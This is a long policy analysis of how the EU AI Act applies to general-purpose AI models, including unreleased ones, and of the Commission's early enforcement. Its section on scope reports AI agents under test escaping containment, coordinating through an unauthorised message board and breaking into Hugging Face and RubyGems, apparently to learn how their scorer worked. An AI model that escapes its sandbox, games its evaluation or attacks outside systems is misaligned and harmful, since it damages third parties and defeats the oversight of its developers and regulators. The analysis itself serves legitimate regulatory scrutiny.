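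The AI Office also works with foreign testers through the network that governments set up in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members include Britain and the United States. The network has run joint tests and compared methods, but it cannot give orders to developers, and membership alone doesn't provide the confidentiality arrangement that Article 78 requires. It could still help the Commission in a dispute over evidence, because officials who had helped design a test would be better able to defend it.

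American cooperation is harder to predict. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and collaborative research. Developers might share less with the centre if they expected its results to reach a European regulator. The US government also already opposes European rules for American models. The centre would have fewer reasons to withhold results about a Chinese model such as Kimi K3.

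## Whether the Act covers models that are not yet sold in Europe

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack. METR investigated independently and published its account in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

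Two OpenAI models powered the agents, as Soares reported. The research model that Andrš discusses, which OpenAI used only internally, had the broadest confirmed role. Model providers' duties had applied for almost a year by the time of the attack, so OpenAI can't use timing as a defence, but it can argue that the Act didn't cover the model because nobody in Europe could buy it.

The Act's wording supports that argument fairly well. The Act probably doesn't cover a model that its developer uses purely for research and never supplies to anyone in the EU, even if the model attacks a European company. But few powerful models meet both conditions, and the Commission has better arguments that the Act covers most of the others than the one its officials gave in October 2026.

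### How the wording differs for systems and models

Article 2(8) excludes from the Act "any research, testing or development activity regarding AI systems or AI models" before they are placed on the market or put into service. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a public Q&A page, also says that research, development and prototyping before a release "are not subject to this regulation".

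The exclusion has an exception for testing in real-world conditions. Article 3 defines this as the temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The definition doesn't mention models, and OpenAI never meant to test anything on Hugging Face, so the exception seems not to cover the agent's actions on the internet. Even if it did, it would only remove an exclusion. The Commission would still need a rule that brings the model into the Act, and the only such rule for models in Article 2 requires the model to be placed on the EU market.

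| Situation | AI system | General-purpose AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Supply to customers in the EU, paid or free | Covered | Covered |
| The developer's own use in the EU | Covered, as "putting into service" | No express rule |
| Use in the EU of output from abroad | Covered | No express rule |
| Research and testing before release | Excluded | Excluded |
| Testing in real-world conditions | Not excluded | Unclear |

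Pistillo concedes that the provisions on models "seem to leave no doubt". He also points out that, oddly, the Act could then apply to a weak AI system that a developer runs for its own staff but not to the same developer's much more powerful general-purpose model.

California's law on frontier AI, Senate Bill 53, avoids this problem by expressly requiring large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models. It therefore covers OpenAI's research model more clearly than the EU AI Act does.

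### Duties that begin before a sale

Other parts of the Act make little sense if none of its rules apply before a model is sold. Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risks from a model's development. Because this duty is in an article rather than the preamble, it has the same legal rank as Article 2(8). Article 52 can also require providers to notify the Commission before training ends.

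The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that a provider should estimate its training compute before it starts the large pre-training run, the main run that gives a model its general abilities, and notify the Commission if the estimate passes the threshold. The Commission also considers the model's life cycle to begin with that run, and expects providers to assess and mitigate systemic risk continuously from then on. According to Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026), the Commission repeated in September 2026 that the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Signatories of the Code of Practice have also agreed to judge whether a model's risks are acceptable before they continue its development, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of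 the Code of Practice*.

The two sets of provisions are compatible if the life-cycle duties apply only to models that reach the market. On this reading, a developer must have managed a model's risks since pre-training if it sells the model in Europe, but has no such duty if it never does. Pistillo warns against confusing what a provider must do before releasing a covered model with whether the Act covers a model that stays in-house.

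The problem with this solution is that nobody knows during training whether the model will be sold in Europe. Suppose a developer starts a large training run in January and plans a European launch for September. In August, a British institute finds that the model can break into computer networks, and the developer cancels the launch. If cancelling also removed the developer's duties retroactively, it could avoid a fine for having managed the risks badly.

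A court might instead hold that the duties apply for as long as the developer plans to sell the model in the EU. This reading would fit the early notification duty and give the Commission power over most models in training at the big laboratories. But the Act doesn't mention the developer's plans, and models the developer never meant to sell would still not be covered.

### What the Commission claimed in October

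In October 2026, after the Commission had begun formally questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents, a Commission official said it would not apply the rules during testing, according to the Italian technology site Punto Informatico. The official added that the Act does apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, and said this had happened with Hugging Face. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, described the Act's reach more broadly in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. He said the Commission can enforce the law "starting from the testing phase" against any provider that suffers a loss of control affecting the internal market.

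However, a product can affect a market without being placed on it. Placing it on the market requires supplying it, and an agent that breaks into a company's servers supplies nothing to that company. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" and that experts have not agreed on how far the AI Office can use its powers on a model before its release.

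The Act's treatment of AI systems strengthens the reply. Lawmakers wrote a rule covering systems whose output is used in Europe, but they wrote no rule for models that depends on what happens there. EU competition law can apply to conduct abroad because of its effects in Europe, but that only shows that the EU could have given the AI Act the same reach.

Four members of the European Parliament share the doubt. They argue that the current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase", which leaves Europeans "unprotected". *EU đề xuất quy định trách nhiệm pháp lý với AI*, an article on the Vietnamese news site Báo Mới, names them as Kim van Sparrentak, Axel Voss, Michael McNamara and Brando Benifei. Benifei led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, so his view of what it leaves out has some value. But a court would give it little weight, because the four are campaigning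 for a new law on AI liability and a gap in the existing law helps their case.

The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the Act better than its wording. Lawmakers wanted to protect Europeans from harms that include loss of control over a model, and it would be perverse to exempt a model that was attacking hospitals on the ground that nobody had bought it. EU courts pay a lot of attention to purpose, but they mostly use it to choose between meanings the words could have, and "supply" can hardly be read to mean an attack. Judges are also reluctant to uphold a fine when the company could not have known from the text that the rule applied to it.

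The Commission would also have to show an effect on the EU market, which the official seems to take for granted. Hugging Face is an American company, but European developers use it. The attack may well have affected some of them, but the Commission would need evidence of this. A case about one of the agents that attacked European companies and websites would be easier.

Another weakness is that if the Act starts to apply only when a model escapes, the developer had no duty under it to keep the test environment secure beforehand. The developer might only have to report the escape and prevent the next one. The September position avoids this problem because under it the duties exist throughout training, but it is harder to reconcile with Article 2(8).

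The Commission's practice doesn't clearly follow either version. According to Soares, the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to submit a report required under the Act about an incident in May. OpenAI's models had escaped from testing and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes code for the Ruby programming language. If the Act required a report, OpenAI already had duties for those models, either because the life-cycle reading is right or because the escape triggered the duty to report.

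### A stronger argument through the AI system

Pistillo offers the Commission a route that doesn't need an escape. It has three steps:

1. An agent consists of a model plus the tools and permissions that let it act, so it is an AI system.
2. A developer puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system for its own use in the EU.
3. Under recital 97, if a provider builds its own model into its own system and then sells the system or puts it into service, the model counts as placed on the market.

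Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* calls the rule in recital 97 a "rather hidden but significant legal fiction". The law firm describes the rule as applying to systems that a company sells. Pistillo extends it to systems that a company only uses, a reading that the words "put into service" allow.

The main weakness is the phrase "in the Union". If engineers in California run the agent on American servers, the company arguably doesn't use it in the EU, though it arguably does if a colleague in Dublin has a login. The Commission might win such a case, but Europeans' protection would depend on whether an employee in the EU has access. The legal fiction also comes only from a recital, not from an article.

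A developer could still argue that its work was all research. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems specifically built and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo thinks this exemption is narrow and compares it with REACH, the EU's law on chemicals, which separates scientific research from research aimed at a product. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, he would exempt a small model that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the result, but not a model that a company uses to improve its products.

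The analogy is imperfect, as Pistillo admits, because some scientific research, such as the Large Hadron Collider, is enormous. But OpenAI would have trouble meeting a test of "controlled conditions", because its agents got out. The word "sole" may be an even bigger problem for developers in general, because a company that tests an unreleased model and also has it write code for a commercial chatbot is not using it solely for research.

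### Five kinds of unreleased or restricted model

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines settle some of the other cases, at least for its own enforcement, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

A model that a company uses **only internally** counts as placed on the market if the internal processes are essential for providing a product or service to others, or if they affect people's rights in the EU. A model that screens customers' messages for dangerous requests would surely qualify. One that writes much of the code for a chatbot sold in Europe might, and a research model that is only run on tests would not. The guidelines don't define "essential", which matters because a company can keep a model in-house for a long time. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release.

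**Restricted release** gives a developer much less protection. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to vetted partners under a programme called Project Glasswing. The Act sets no minimum number of customers, and under the guidelines a model is on the market once its developer first makes it available in the EU through an API or a cloud service, so one partner in the EU would be enough. A partner that uses the model to secure its own software is using it for business, not testing it for Anthropic, which would weaken any argument that a preview is still a test. Mondaq treats the restriction as a way of complying with the Act, since the guidance on mitigating systemic risk suggests staged access and vetted users.

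A foreign government's export controls can complicate whether the Act covers a model. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) mentions that US export controls led to the withdrawal of a model based on Mythos. If Europeans already had access to such a model, its provider's duties would arguably continue, because the Commission considers that they last until the model is retired. If the controls came first, the model would never have reached the EU market. In either case, the EU may have difficulty getting access to the model for testing. The New Indian Express reports that it took the EU months to test Mythos after the export control orders, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again.

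Sometimes a developer withholds a model from Europe, but another company builds it into a product sold there. Suppose an American laboratory supplies a model to a Canadian software firm, which builds it into an accounting assistant and sells that in France. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the model reaches the EU market with the assistant, and the laboratory is normally its provider. But if the laboratory has clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU, including for products that other firms build on the model, the Canadian firm becomes the provider.

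The Canadian firm might then owe all the duties for a model with systemic risk, although it can't see the training data or change the weights. If a British institute found a danger in the model, the Commission could demand safeguards that the firm has no means of building into it, while the laboratory that could build them has no duty to do so. The firm's only practical choice might be to switch to another model. A laboratory can bring this about with a paragraph in its contract, although a paragraph it never enforced might not count as a clear exclusion.

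Whether the Act covers an unreleased successor depends on how the developer made it. The Commission treats everything a provider builds on the same large pre-training run as one model, so a developer that trains a marketed model further can't claim that the new version is a separate, unreleased model with no duties. But a successor with its own pre-training run is a new model, and the dispute about testing applies to it too.

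This rule weakens Moonshot's possible objection that tests of Kimi K3 prove nothing about K3.1 Pro, because the guidelines treat the two as stages of the same model. For the Hugging Face attack, the rule suggests that the Commission should ask OpenAI which pre-training run its research model came from. If OpenAI already sold another model from that run in Europe, the Commission wouldn't need its theory about escapes. Outsiders usually can't tell whether two models came from the same run, because version numbers don't show it.

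Developers that publish their weights have the weakest claim to be outside the Act. Under the guidelines, a model is on the market once somebody uploads it to a public repository for direct download in the EU. If a Chinese company uploads its weights to Hugging Face, that company is the provider, not Hugging Face. This is true even if the company has no office, server or paying customer in Europe, and it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. The upload must be part of a commercial activity, which is easy to show for a company that uses free models to promote its paid services, but harder for a university.

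A Chinese developer could block European visitors and exclude the EU in its licence. If someone else then uploaded the weights elsewhere, the developer could reasonably argue that it had not placed the model on the EU market. But Moonshot, or any other developer that wants programmers worldwide to use its model, is unlikely to impose these restrictions.

### Findings that the Commission can't act on

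On the more cautious reading of the Act, the Commission has no power over the developer when a foreign finding concerns:

- a model that the developer has used solely for research and testing, probably including one whose release it cancelled because of the finding
- a model available only to customers outside the EU, as long as no product containing it reaches Europe
- a model that the developer has clearly barred from the EU, even if another firm builds it into a product sold there

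The worst findings may end up in the first group, because they are the most likely to stop a release. If the developer kept using the model for anything essential to its products, the Act would cover it again, but outsiders might not know about that use.

A finding about a model the Act doesn't cover can still be useful against the company that made it. If a tester shows that OpenAI's test environments leak, the Commission can ask whether OpenAI used the same environments for a model it sells in Europe. The finding would also make it harder for OpenAI to claim that it didn't know agents could behave this way. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that providers can respond to an incident by saying they have shut down the model and are using a different one. That response would make an order about the old model moot, but the Commission could still ask about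 the company's testing.

Companies may also cooperate without being sure they have to. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their summer incidents before telling the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

### What would settle the dispute

Only the Court of Justice could settle what the current text means. The Commission would first have to adopt a decision that depends on whether the Act covers models not yet sold in Europe, such as a fine for refusing to hand over documents about an internal model, and the developer would have to challenge it. No such dispute will arise as long as developers voluntarily answer questions about their internal models. A case would start in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, and an appeal could add years.

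Revised guidelines would be quicker. The Commission has promised to update the 2025 version when technology or the market requires it. The Commission could explain when an internal process is essential, whether a login in Dublin counts as use in the EU, and what happens to the duties when a developer cancels a release. It could also choose between its September and October positions. Developers would then know what to expect from the AI Office, although a court could still disagree.

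Parliament and the member states could close much of the gap by adding "putting into service" to the clause on models in Article 2, as they did for systems. To cover a model that a company uses only in California, they would also need a rule that doesn't depend on use in the EU. The four MEPs instead want a law that helps people harmed by AI claim compensation. Such a law could make developers more careful about testing, but it wouldn't by itself let the AI Office inspect an unreleased model.

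New EU rules on liability for defective products, which apply from 9 December 2026, leave a similar question open. Gori explains that a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. If an AI agent escaped, a court would have to decide whether that argument is a sufficient defence or whether the developer must also show what it did to prevent the escape.

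## What the first months of enforcement show

The AI Office first used its new powers on 24 August 2026, 22 days after receiving them, when it sent developers formal questions. It sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions in November. By the end of November, no stronger action had become public.

### The date and form of the August requests

Mondaq dates the first requests for information to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. The earlier date is almost certainly right. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm acts as the EU representative of model providers, so he has probably seen the requests. Virkkunen also discussed the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, and said the Commission had used its powers that week. The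 later date may come from Virkkunen's LinkedIn post about enforcement, posted on the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

According to Mätzler, the documents were titled "Simple request for information", which is a technical term elsewhere in EU law. Under the EU's competition rules and the Digital Services Act, a company can leave a simple request unanswered without risking a fine, but it can't give a false answer. The Commission has to adopt a formal decision before it can penalize the company for not answering. Article 91 of the AI Act doesn't provide for optional requests of this kind to model providers.

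The title therefore sounds milder than the law. A company that ignored the request could have argued that the word "simple" made it voluntary. Euractiv describes a cautious procedure in which the Commission sends a second request if the company doesn't answer the first, and can fine the company if it still doesn't reply. Article 91 doesn't require the second request, but sending it would make a fine easier to defend in court.

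### Ten safety requests, not thirty

The Commission sent two sets of requests, and press reports often merge them. One went to the developers of the most advanced models and concerned safety and security. The other concerned copyright and training data.

Euractiv and Mondaq both report that more than 30 companies received the copyright requests. But Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* reports that on 1 September the Commission gave "more than 30" as the number of companies that had received requests about either safety or copyright. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that on 9 October Virkkunen said about 10 companies had been asked about safety and about 20 about copyright, which fits a combined total of just over 30 fairly well. A claim that the EU questioned 30 companies about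 dangerous models would therefore probably overstate the number asked about safety threefold.

The copyright requests went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. A missing summary is much easier to prove than a badly managed systemic risk, so the first fine for a model provider could easily be about paperwork.

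In its safety requests, the Commission asked how companies protect their models from theft by people or by an AI, and how they monitor a model's use after release. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), it also asked whether models run in environments they can't break out of. Other questions covered how much access developers give outside evaluators and what they do with outside safety recommendations.

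This last topic brings foreign findings into EU enforcement. A developer that has worked with Britain's AI Security Institute or with METR would have to describe the access it gave them and how it responded to their advice. Virkkunen's public descriptions don't show whether the Commission also asked for the evaluators' reports.

Virkkunen said the Commission had enclosed guidance on how external evaluations should work. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* quotes her telling Portuguese journalists in November that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to use outside experts. That goes further than Article 55, which requires developers to test their models but doesn't require them to use outsiders. The expectation of outside testing comes mainly from the Code of Practice, so a developer that hasn't signed the Code, such as Meta, could object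 if the Commission treated a lack of outside testing as a breach in itself.

Virkkunen also confirmed that Chinese companies had received requests but did not name them. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the recipients are in the United States, Europe and Asia. Some providers did not receive a request. Virkkunen said this was because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

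All the companies had replied by 9 November and the AI Office was analysing their answers, she said in Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. She was speaking about the safety requests, so any Chinese developer that received one had replied too. This is the best evidence so far that the Act works across borders, since companies based outside the EU answered questions from Brussels. But the answers are confidential, and a company can reply on time without disclosing much.

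### Was there an investigation?

The Commission did not name the recipients for more than six weeks. On 9 October it first confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Five days later Euronews reported that the Commission was investigating both companies over their agents' attacks on outside organisations, and other outlets also called it an investigation.

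That is accurate in everyday language. Constantin, citing Euronews, reports that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, and that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. But nothing in the public record shows that the Commission had opened proceedings that could end in a fine. The rules for such proceedings were available, since the regulation described in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* entered into force on 10 August.

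Virkkunen's remarks in Lisbon on 9 November suggest that no such proceedings existed. When journalists asked what might happen next, she replied that the first actions are always requests for information, but that the Commission could also start investigations. She probably would not have said this if she had already opened one. The distinction matters to the companies because only formal proceedings entitle them to receive the Commission's preliminary findings and see the file.

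It is also unclear which requests Euronews meant. The Commission didn't send its specific questions about the incidents until November, so the October report may refer to the general safety requests from August, or to another request in between that the Commission didn't announce.

### The panel's October meeting and the November questions

On 9 October, the scientific panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen. The European Commission lists three subjects for the meeting: incidents in which developers lost control of their models, whether people can still monitor what models do, and recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build better AI systems).

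Four weeks later, on 6 November, the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission, it asked about "all instances in which models breached containment", whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessment and security as a result. Diário de Notícias adds that the Office asked which models were involved, and Uuk notes that it also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

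The word "all" matters in these questions because developers choose which incidents to disclose when they publish their own reports. If a developer intentionally or negligently leaves an incident out of its answer to a formal request, the Commission can fine it for an incomplete answer. Answers to the question about effects in the EU could also give the Commission facts it needs for its disputed claim that the Act covers models that escape from testing.

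These requests are the clearest case so far of a danger abroad leading to a duty under the Act. The best-known incident began in an American company's tests and hit another American company, and the developer then had to answer a European authority's questions about it. But the duty was only to supply information, and no public order required either company to make a model safer.

The Commission says the panel contributed questions to these requests, but not which ones. Monitoring was on the panel's October agenda and among the subjects of the November requests, so the panel may well have suggested it. The AI Office could also have thought of it independently, since officials had put it on the agenda or at least agreed to discuss it.

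This informal route didn't require 31 votes or a written case against a particular model, as a qualified alert does, and the members' advice became part of a binding request within a month. But the Office had no duty to use their questions, and outsiders can't compare what the panel proposed with what the Office sent. Panel members who wanted a tougher step, such as a model evaluation, would gain little from this route if the Office preferred to keep asking questions.

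The panel met again on 23 November, in person for the first time. The AI Office briefed members on its enforcement and invited them to suggest topics for future work. Almost six months after the Commission announced their appointment, the members were still discussing the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyberattack, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They may need this work before they can judge a complicated foreign test, let alone draft an alert about one.

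### Incidents the Commission read about in the press

In Lisbon, Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, but acknowledged that the Commission still lacked a complete picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She thought the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

EU officials said in July that both companies had come to them before disclosing the incidents publicly, Euronext reported. But a company may report one incident and miss or withhold another. OpenAI, for example, had failed to report the RubyGems incident in May, though Virkkunen didn't say whether that was one of the cases she meant.

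A late report isn't necessarily a breach. Virkkunen said companies must always report an incident, but the Act requires them to report only serious incidents, which it defines narrowly. An agent that breaks into a server without causing serious harm might not qualify. The Commission may therefore have read in the press about some events that nobody had to report and others that a provider should have reported.

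Stricter reporting duties would only partly solve this. The Straits Times' *AI worms, ‘major’ incident fears spur safety calls at industry summit* reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for mandatory incident reporting at an industry summit in Dublin on 14 October. The EU already requires this for the most capable models, but a company can't report an attack it hasn't noticed. OpenAI discovered its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack a week after the attack ended. The victim, an outside evaluator or a foreign government institute may know about such an incident before the developer does, but the Act doesn't require any of them to tell the AI Office.

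Virkkunen said the two companies that received the November questions weren't the only ones with incidents, and Borak mentions hacking incidents involving Meta's models. The Office may have started with the most serious cases, or with the companies that had disclosed the most. If disclosure was the reason, developers have an incentive to keep quiet about incidents to avoid extra questions.

### No published alert, evaluation or fine

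The public record at the end of November 2026 was short, but some steps could have happened without outsiders knowing.

| Step | Public record by late November 2026 | Could the Commission have kept one quiet? |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Requests in August and further questions in November | Yes, it withheld the recipients' names for weeks |
| Qualified alert | None | Yes, no clear duty to publish alerts |
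| Model evaluation | None | Yes, at least for a while |
| Request for safeguards | None | Yes, at least for a while |
| Restriction or withdrawal | None | Unlikely, because customers would notice |
| Fine | None | Unlikely, because the Commission normally announces its fines |

It is therefore safer to say that no alerts or evaluations have been published than that none have been made. Two meeting summaries make it more likely that there were none. The AI Office has to consult the AI Board before it evaluates a model, and Uuk's summary of the Board's meeting on 18 November mentions no evaluations or alerts. The Commission's account of the scientific panel's meeting five days later doesn't mention any either. But both are short public summaries of closed meetings, and officials could have left out anything confidential.

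On 2 December the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta about "nudification" apps on their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*. The AI Act's ban on such apps took effect that day, but the Commission used the Digital Services Act. The requests should be counted separately from enforcement on general-purpose AI models because they did not concern dangerous capabilities in those models.

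### Staff, outside testers and access

In June 2026, the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to a reply from Virkkunen to the European Parliament quoted in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Stan's later figure of 36 may reflect a different way of counting or departures. Either figure means about four people for each of the roughly 10 companies that received safety requests, if the staff do no other work. That should be enough to read the companies' answers, but a serious evaluation of even one leading model could occupy much of the unit.

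The Office planned to buy some of this expertise. It invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, including a separate contract for evaluating the safety and security of AI agents, according to the European Commission. The focus on agents is appropriate after the summer's incidents. However, the call for bids shows only that the Office wanted help, not that testers were ready when its powers began. Abate's appointment as Lead Scientific Adviser gave the Office a senior expert but did little to increase its staff.

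Access to models had been uneven before August. In May, OpenAI offered the Commission access, but talks with Anthropic had not got that far, a Commission spokesman said, according to the American radio station KFGO. The Commission hadn't yet decided who would use OpenAI's offer. The Decoder lists the AI Office and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, as candidates. By June, Anthropic had offered ENISA access to Mythos.

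These offers were to help defend European networks against cyberattack, so they don't show how a developer would respond to a formal evaluation. In its letter, OpenAI promised European institutions access to "defensive tools". An evaluator might want the model's weights or a version without its filters, which are far more sensitive. The Commission has been able to demand such access since August, but there is no public sign that it has.

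### Caution or reluctance

The simplest explanation for the record is that enforcement had only just begun. The Commission had said it would rely mainly on dialogue with companies and use its formal powers when that wasn't enough, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. The summer's incidents followed this pattern. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied documents voluntarily, the Office found them inadequate, and formal questions followed. Other EU technology cases have taken much longer. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and fined it two years later.

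The critics who suspect reluctance can cite the Commission's own statements. Virkkunen said in Dublin that AI companies weren't investing enough time and resources in testing their models. In October she said that a company shouldn't put a system on the market if it considers that system very dangerous. If she believed the leading developers tested their models badly, a model evaluation would have been a natural response, and the Office didn't need to request documents first. Instead, the Office waited until 6 November to send detailed questions about attacks in July, and it was still analysing the August answers eleven weeks after requesting them.

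The record up to November looks more like ordinary caution, slowed by a small staff, than reluctance. The Office sent its first requests fairly quickly, within about three weeks, and its second round was narrower and harder to evade. The absence of a fine after four months is weak evidence of reluctance, because even a determined regulator would have needed time to establish a breach and hear the company. The lack of any published evaluation is a better reason for concern, especially since the Office told companies how outsiders should test their models before it had publicly tested one itself.

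The replies to the November questions will make it easier to tell whether caution or reluctance explains the Office's conduct. If OpenAI or Anthropic gives a vague account of its escapes and the Office responds with a third set of questions, caution will be a much less convincing explanation. If the Office evaluates one of the models involved, that will be strong evidence against reluctance, even if it finds nothing wrong.

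## Whether the EU could and would take a foreign model off its market

On 11 September 2026, after a summer of incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a journalist asked the Commission what it could do about them. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public over specific incidents. The Commission's other powers depend heavily on this threat, because a rich developer can pay a fine and keep selling, but it loses its European customers if it has to switch the model off.

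The EU could probably make a developer cut off most Europeans' access within days to a model that runs on the developer's servers, but it couldn't retrieve a model that people have already downloaded. It could plausibly impose a temporary or partial restriction after a serious incident in Europe. It is unlikely to force a leading American model off the market permanently, because European companies and cyber defenders would lose a tool they rely on and the United States might retaliate.

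### What an order would do to different models

The definitions of withdrawal and recall in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 3* cover only AI systems. But the Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces on its *Article 94* page, mentions "withdrawing or recalling the model", so lawmakers wanted these powers to cover models too.

The AI Act leaves open the details of requests under Article 93. The European Commission's procedural regulation of July 2026 doesn't supply them, since its scope clause covers evaluations and fines but not these requests. The Commission would therefore have to specify in each request what the provider must switch off, by when, and how to prove it has done so.

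Taking a model off the EU market is easiest when it stays on the developer's servers and customers reach it through a chatbot or an API (an interface that lets other companies' software use the model). The developer can refuse requests from EU internet addresses and close accounts with EU billing details. It can also switch off a single function, such as the ability to act as an agent. Some people would get round a block with a VPN, which makes them appear to be in another country, but most businesses wouldn't, because they need contracts, invoices and support.

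A case from June 2026 shows how quickly a developer can withdraw a model. According to Mediafax's *SUA limitează accesul străinilor la AI avansată*, the US government asked Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its most advanced models on national-security grounds. That Friday, Anthropic announced it would "abruptly disable" them.

If a model is **part of a European company's product**, the order would also hurt a company that had broken no rule. Cornelißen notes that a measure against the provider places no new duties on a firm building on Claude or GPT. But the firm's product stops working if the model disappears. He advises companies to write their software so that they can switch models by changing a setting, and to practise switching to a second supplier. Switching would be harder for a maker of hospital software, which would have to retest the whole product with the new model.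 The Commission could give existing customers a few months to switch, but the danger would remain during that time.

Some customers run a licensed copy of a model on servers they control. A recall would then require the provider to end the licence and the customer to delete the copy. Neither the provider nor the Commission could easily check that the customer had kept no backup.

Models with **published weights** are the hardest to take off the market. The developer can delete its own upload, but it has no technical means of disabling other people's copies and often no legal right to do so. DeepSeek, for example, released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and redistribute the model and has no clause for revoking that permission. Even a model with three trillion parameters, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, fits on an ordinary hard drive if each parameter is compressed to half a byte,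 because it then takes up about 1.5 terabytes.

Running a model of that size takes a cluster of expensive chips, so an order could still have some effect. European cloud companies might stop offering the model, and authorities could act against individual AI systems built on it if they found those systems dangerous. But a criminal could rent servers outside Europe.

### How much each kind of developer would lose

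Google has the most to lose among the large developers. Its parent company, Alphabet, earned about 29% of its 2024 revenue, or roughly $100 billion, in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Most of that came from advertising, so losing the European market for one AI model would cost Google far less than that. But it has offices and data centres in several EU countries, and the Commission could collect a fine from those assets without help from an American court.

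OpenAI has fewer assets in Europe but many users. Nair's *ChatGPT Is Now Under the EU's Strictest Digital Rulebook* reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. The Digital Services Act sets the threshold for that category at 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI had reported about 120 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function there for the six months to September 2025, more than a quarter of the EU's population. Many of them pay nothing, so the number of users is a poor guide to revenue.

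For a company with large European sales, a withdrawal soon costs more than a fine. The developer in the earlier example had a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, €2 billion of it in Europe, and faced a maximum fine of €600 million. If it had to take all its models off the EU market, it would lose about €5.5 million in sales a day, and the lost sales would exceed the maximum fine after about 110 days. Customers who had moved to a competitor by then might not come back.

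The EU would have less leverage over a developer with users in Europe but few assets there, such as DeepSeek, whose chatbot app is free. The developer would lose little revenue by leaving the EU market, and the Commission would struggle to collect a fine because courts outside the EU don't usually enforce another government's penalties. If the developer refused to block European users, the Commission would need help from app stores or internet providers, but Article 93 lets it make requests only to the model's provider. The developer's authorised representative in the EU could resign in protest, but that wouldn't stop the service.

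A developer that publishes free weights, such as Moonshot, loses no sales when Europeans can't download them. It might still comply to protect its paid API and its reputation with European businesses. A bank or carmaker would probably avoid a model that the EU had formally withdrawn, even if its engineers already had a copy. The Commission therefore has some influence over developers that want European corporate customers, but very little over others.

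### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, has acted against ChatGPT and DeepSeek. On 31 March 2023 it announced an order for OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. The Garante said OpenAI had no proper legal basis for training on personal data and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the same day and restored it on 28 April, after adding privacy information, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, and OpenAI said it would appeal.

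OpenAI, an American developer, therefore changed its product within four weeks of a European order, but it only had to add notices and settings. A developer whose model helps people break into computer networks might need months to fix it, and might not know how. The Garante also acted under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, which expressly lets authorities restrict data processing. It didn't have to assess how dangerous the model was. Under the AI Act, the Commission would act for 27 countries at once, so the developer would face much more pressure and customers would face much more disruption.

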